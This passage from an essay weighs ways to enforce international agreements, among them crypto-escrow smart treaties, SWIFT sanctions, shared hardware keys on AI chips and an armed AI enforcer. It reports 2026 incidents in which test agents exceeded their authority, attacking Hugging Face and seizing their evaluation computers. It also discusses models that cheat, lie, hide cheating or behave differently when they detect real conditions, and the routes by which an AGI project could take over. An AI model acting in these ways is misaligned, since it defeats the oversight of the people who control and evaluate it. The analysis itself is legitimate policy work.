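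In the earlier example of the disputed province, if country B received its share in equal yearly payments, it would have 2.7 billion euros still to come after the first year, but could expect 5.3 billion from a war. Its deposit would therefore have to exceed 2.6 billion to deter it from attacking. If the cryptocurrency then lost half its value, B would stand to lose only 1.3 billion and would attack. To guard against such a fall, B would have to deposit more than 5.2 billion at the start. Lehmann points out that cryptocurrencies have been far more volatile than ordinary money, so a smart treaty needs bigger deposits than an ordinary escrow account.

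Acquiring so much cryptocurrency would be difficult. In 2024 the Bitcoin network created about 450 new coins a day, worth around 30 million dollars, and paid them to the people whose computers maintained its transaction record. At that rate, a country that supplied a tenth of the network's computing power would need roughly three and a half years to earn four billion dollars. Buying the coins would be quicker, but nobody knows how many billions of dollars' worth a single buyer could obtain at current prices or later resell.

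A harder problem is that the contract can't observe a war. It can use only information on the blockchain, so somebody has to report the attack. Reinsberg suggested a prediction market, in which people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. But such a market needs an outside judge to decide who has won. Lehmann argues that if the market instead treated its own price as the truth, it would resemble a bubble and traders could manipulate it. Reinsberg also suggested sensors connected to the internet, but these can fail or raise false alarms, and whoever runs them becomes the judge. An AI system that read satellite images would have the same problem, because the countries would have to trust the people who trained it and supplied the images.

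The accounts are a weak point too. A private key, a long secret number, controls each one. If the judge lost its key, nobody could ever report a breach, and anyone who stole the key could send the deposits to either country. People can also sometimes override a blockchain. In 2016 somebody exploited a programming error in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain to take cryptocurrency worth 50 million dollars, and the people who ran the network rewrote its history to undo the theft.

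Under a smart treaty, the two countries must first agree on the text and pay the deposits. After that, the treaty runs without their help, as long as the judge and the network's operators do their part. The countries can change the terms only if they wrote a way to do so into the program. But the treaty can take only their deposits, so a state that wants the province more than its money can attack and accept the loss, much as Hungary treated its fines as the price of its asylum rules.

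Ordinary escrow accounts have served a similar purpose with less trouble. In 1981, Iran placed $3.95 billion (in 2024 prices) in escrow under the agreement that ended the hostage crisis with the United States. In 2003, Libya deposited $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank to get sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing lifted. Lehmann thinks a smart treaty's main advantage over such accounts is that it puts the money outside every country's jurisdiction.

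### Sanctions through payment networks

Governments already enforce demands on other states by restricting their access to international payments. Banks around the world exchange payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. In March 2012 SWIFT cut off the Iranian banks that the European Union had blacklisted, because EU law required it to. Iran's government had no part in carrying out the measure, so it could not delay or weaken it the way an EU member state can delay a directive.

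The freezing of Russia's reserves in 2022 shows that such measures need the cooperation of the states that impose them. The European Union, the United States and their allies blocked about 300 billion dollars belonging to the Russian central bank, most of it at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels. Russia could do little about it, but the EU's members had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have released the money. In December 2025 the Council removed that risk by using an emergency article of the treaties to extend the freeze indefinitely by qualified majority. Later that month EU leaders dropped a plan to lend the frozen money to Ukraine and agreed to borrow instead, largely because Belgium feared it would be liable if Russia sued.

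Software could make such a freeze faster and more thorough, and banks already use it to check payments against lists of sanctioned people. But replacing every clerk with an AI system wouldn't remove the need for Belgium's cooperation, or for a Council decision to impose the freeze. The enforcer also has to keep its targets on the payment network. Russia began building its own system for payment messages in 2014, after some politicians called for cutting it off from SWIFT, and China has a payment system of its own. An AI enforcer that worked through the banks would face the same limit, and would be weakest against the large states that can afford an alternative.

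### Keys to each other's chips

The chips that run AI systems are harder to replace than a payment network. Finke mentions an arrangement in which the signatories to a treaty hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. For this idea, Finke cites a 2025 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart on ways to verify agreements about AI, and Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), part of a series for the British research agency ARIA.

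The basic device is a second, smaller processor attached to each AI chip, with a tamper-resistant casing around both. The small processor monitors the data going in and out, keeps it confidential, and can block any computation that breaks the agreed rules, according to Ammann, who helped develop the idea, in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Designers could try checking with software alone, but the cryptography still requires far too much computation for AI, and people can tamper with less demanding methods, according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

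The small processor can also stop the chip from running without an operating licence. Suppose that five countries fit such processors to the chips in every large data centre on their territory, and that each data centre needs a new licence every month, signed by all five governments. If one government suspects that another country is training a forbidden model, it doesn't sign, and the suspected country's chips stop at the end of the month.

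The countries must first trust the device. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the US National Security Agency once hid weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and a state might fear the same of this device. The countries could design it together and make each other justify every choice. Or two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the chip, which would lock if the two disagreed. The blocs could also build the protective casings for each other's chips, since each would want to make a casing that the other could not open. But Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc alone design the small processor for the other's chips, because a hidden flaw in the licence mechanism might let that bloc restrict the chips in unexpected ways.

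An international body would then have to oversee the factories that make the devices, and keep a register of chip plants, data centres and any powerful chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for cheating, as they do for nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty would ban training runs above a certain size, also rely on intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips by tracking sales and power consumption, carrying out inspections and listening to whistleblowers. A government that doesn't want to find its own hidden chips could therefore neglect the search, just as a European government can neglect its labour inspections, although foreign intelligence agencies would be searching too.

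The risk of a shutdown also depends on how many signatures are needed. Suppose that each of the five governments has a 2 per cent chance every month of refusing to sign, and that their refusals are independent. If all five must sign, there is a 70 per cent chance of at least one shutdown in a year. If any four are enough, the chance falls below 5 per cent, but a government that catches a rival cheating can no longer shut the system down alone, which was the reason for sharing the keys. In practice, governments would often refuse together, because quarrels tend to divide countries into camps.

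European Union member states can stop the Union's rules from working by not enforcing them. Under shared keys, a government that wants to escape the rules has to act, for example by smuggling chips or building them in secret. The agreement still needs the constant cooperation of governments, because each can stop the others' computers by not signing their licences. A government therefore has no quiet way to resist a rule applied to itself, but if it loses its own licence, it can retaliate by refusing to sign everyone else's. Small countries might gain the most from this if their signatures count as much as a great power's, so the great powers would probably object.

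Aarne and Petrie also consider rules that the parties could change after the devices are installed. Each update would need the agreement of named approvers or a large majority, and would expire after a limited time. If the parties could not agree on a new update before the last one expired, a baseline set of rules would apply. A country that preferred the baseline to the current rules could therefore get its way by refusing every compromise.

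A newer proposal doesn't need keys. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that chip makers switch to making only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, described the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* as a pause of perhaps ten years. Nobody would need to watch the new chips or license them each month, because the limit would be built into them. Governments would still have to mandate the switch and keep factories from making training chips, and the plan needs some way to deal with the millions of training chips already in use. It relies on the near-monopolies in chip making, so it becomes harder as more countries build their own industries. Ending the pause early would take as long as it takes to build training chips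 again.

### An enforcer with weapons

Withholding chips would do little to stop a state whose tanks were already crossing a border. A joint enforcer with weapons could respond to an invasion, but its founders would have to give up far more. They would have to agree on its rules, train it together and check that none of them had sabotaged it. Then each would hand over weapons, probably in stages, since none of them would want to go first. They would also need to supply it with sites, electricity, ammunition and repairs until it could provide these for itself.

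Whether an AI enforcer still needed its founders after it was set up would depend largely on its strength compared with theirs. Suppose two founding powers each have 100 units of military strength and, very crudely, the larger total always wins. An enforcer with 20 units could stop one from attacking only with the other's help, so it would depend on a state every time it acted. With 150 units, it could defeat either power alone, but the two together could still defeat it. With 250 units, it could defeat both together.

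The middle position looks the most attractive. It resembles the European rule on treaty change, under which the members can change anything, but only together. It would be hard to maintain, though. If one power secretly built up to 160 units, the enforcer could no longer restrain it. If the agreement worked and both powers disarmed to 50 units, an enforcer that kept its 150 would be stronger than both together. It would therefore have to disarm with them, to between 50 and 100 units, and the powers would have to make sure it did so while they still could. Nuclear weapons complicate this comparison, because a state with a few missiles that could survive an attack can deter a much stronger opponent.

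If the enforcer also had to respect the understanding Bessent described, a human would have to approve any major use of force. The two powers could each appoint an officer and require both to agree, but then the attacker's officer could block the response. If they appointed officers from neutral countries instead, those officers would become a trusted third party, like the judge in a smart treaty. The approval might also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

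The founding states could change the rules later only if the enforcer accepted their instructions or was weak enough for them to overpower. An exit clause would also depend on one of these conditions. States would therefore be needed at the start, and enforcement could run without them later only if they gave the enforcer enough force and supplies of its own.

### What the incidents of 2026 mean for trust

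An AI enforcer also has to keep doing what its founders intended. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authority. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, attributes such behaviour to how developers train models. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to pursue them, and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers punish the cheating, some models learn to hide it better. Nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Christiano was speaking for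 himself, not the foundation.

An enforcer trained in the same way might learn to score well rather than to enforce the treaty. It might report innocent factories if it were rewarded for catching breaches, or stop reporting powerful governments if it were penalised whenever a government complained. Its founders could test it on staged breaches, but it might behave differently once it recognised that a breach was real.

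OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are good enough. It said even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On the same day Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the government block unsafe models and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). These companies might benefit from rules that slow their rivals, as OpenAI acknowledged when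 it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone. But they know their own systems better than any government does, and they are asking for more human supervision.

An AI system might still be able to enforce a treaty. The Hugging Face agents were being tested on their hacking skills, and a system that only compares factory photographs would have fewer ways to do harm. Human enforcers are unreliable too, as the Commission showed when it stopped pursuing governments whose support it wanted. How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. The software watching the thousand missile factories raised 52,000 alarms a year. If it judged 99.9 per cent of them correctly without human help, it would still make 52 mistakes a year. Those mistakes would be a nuisance if the system could only send inspectors, but if it could disable a country's factories or launch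 missiles, they would make it more dangerous than the cheating it was meant to prevent.

Experience could build trust in an AI monitor, because inspectors can check thousands of its judgements. An AI enforcer with weapons would rarely have to fight if it worked, so its founders would learn little about how it behaves in war until a war started. For now, the evidence supports keeping people involved in decisions where a mistake would be serious, and those people need an employer that the parties trust.

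### The first project to build AGI

All these designs begin with an agreement, but Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without one. If people can make AI systems reliably follow instructions, the obvious choice is to have them follow the project's governing board, which would then control its AGI systems and whatever they built next. If those systems improved AI very quickly, in an intelligence explosion, the project could soon be so far ahead that nobody could resist it. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop others from building anything similar.

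Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but nobody knows how fast it would be, how long it would last or how few people would control it. Forethought presents its piece as unfinished work and calls its examples speculative. It considers a private company the least likely to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government could monitor it and take it over, while a government-run project answers to no higher authority.

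Other countries could still threaten the leading one with war, or refuse to supply parts it needs to make chips, until it shared its model. Refusing parts would be a weaker threat than it sounds, because the project would keep the chips it already had. If AI systems improved mainly by finding better methods, an embargo might not hurt the project until the contest was over. Shared keys would give other countries much faster leverage because they could also stop the installed chips. But the leading country would have to accept shared keys before it was far ahead, and it would probably become less willing to do so as its lead grew.

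The project's location also matters. Trump has said that he won't let American companies build data centres abroad. If he keeps to that, no foreign government will host an American project or be able to cut its power.

Forethought would prefer that several democracies run the project together, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But it points out that the coalition could include the whole chip supply chain, which would leave outsiders unable to gain leverage by withholding chips. They would have to rely on promises of benefits and of respect for their sovereignty. Forethought wants these promises to be credible, but without chips to withhold or a key to the project's computers, outsiders could do little to enforce them.
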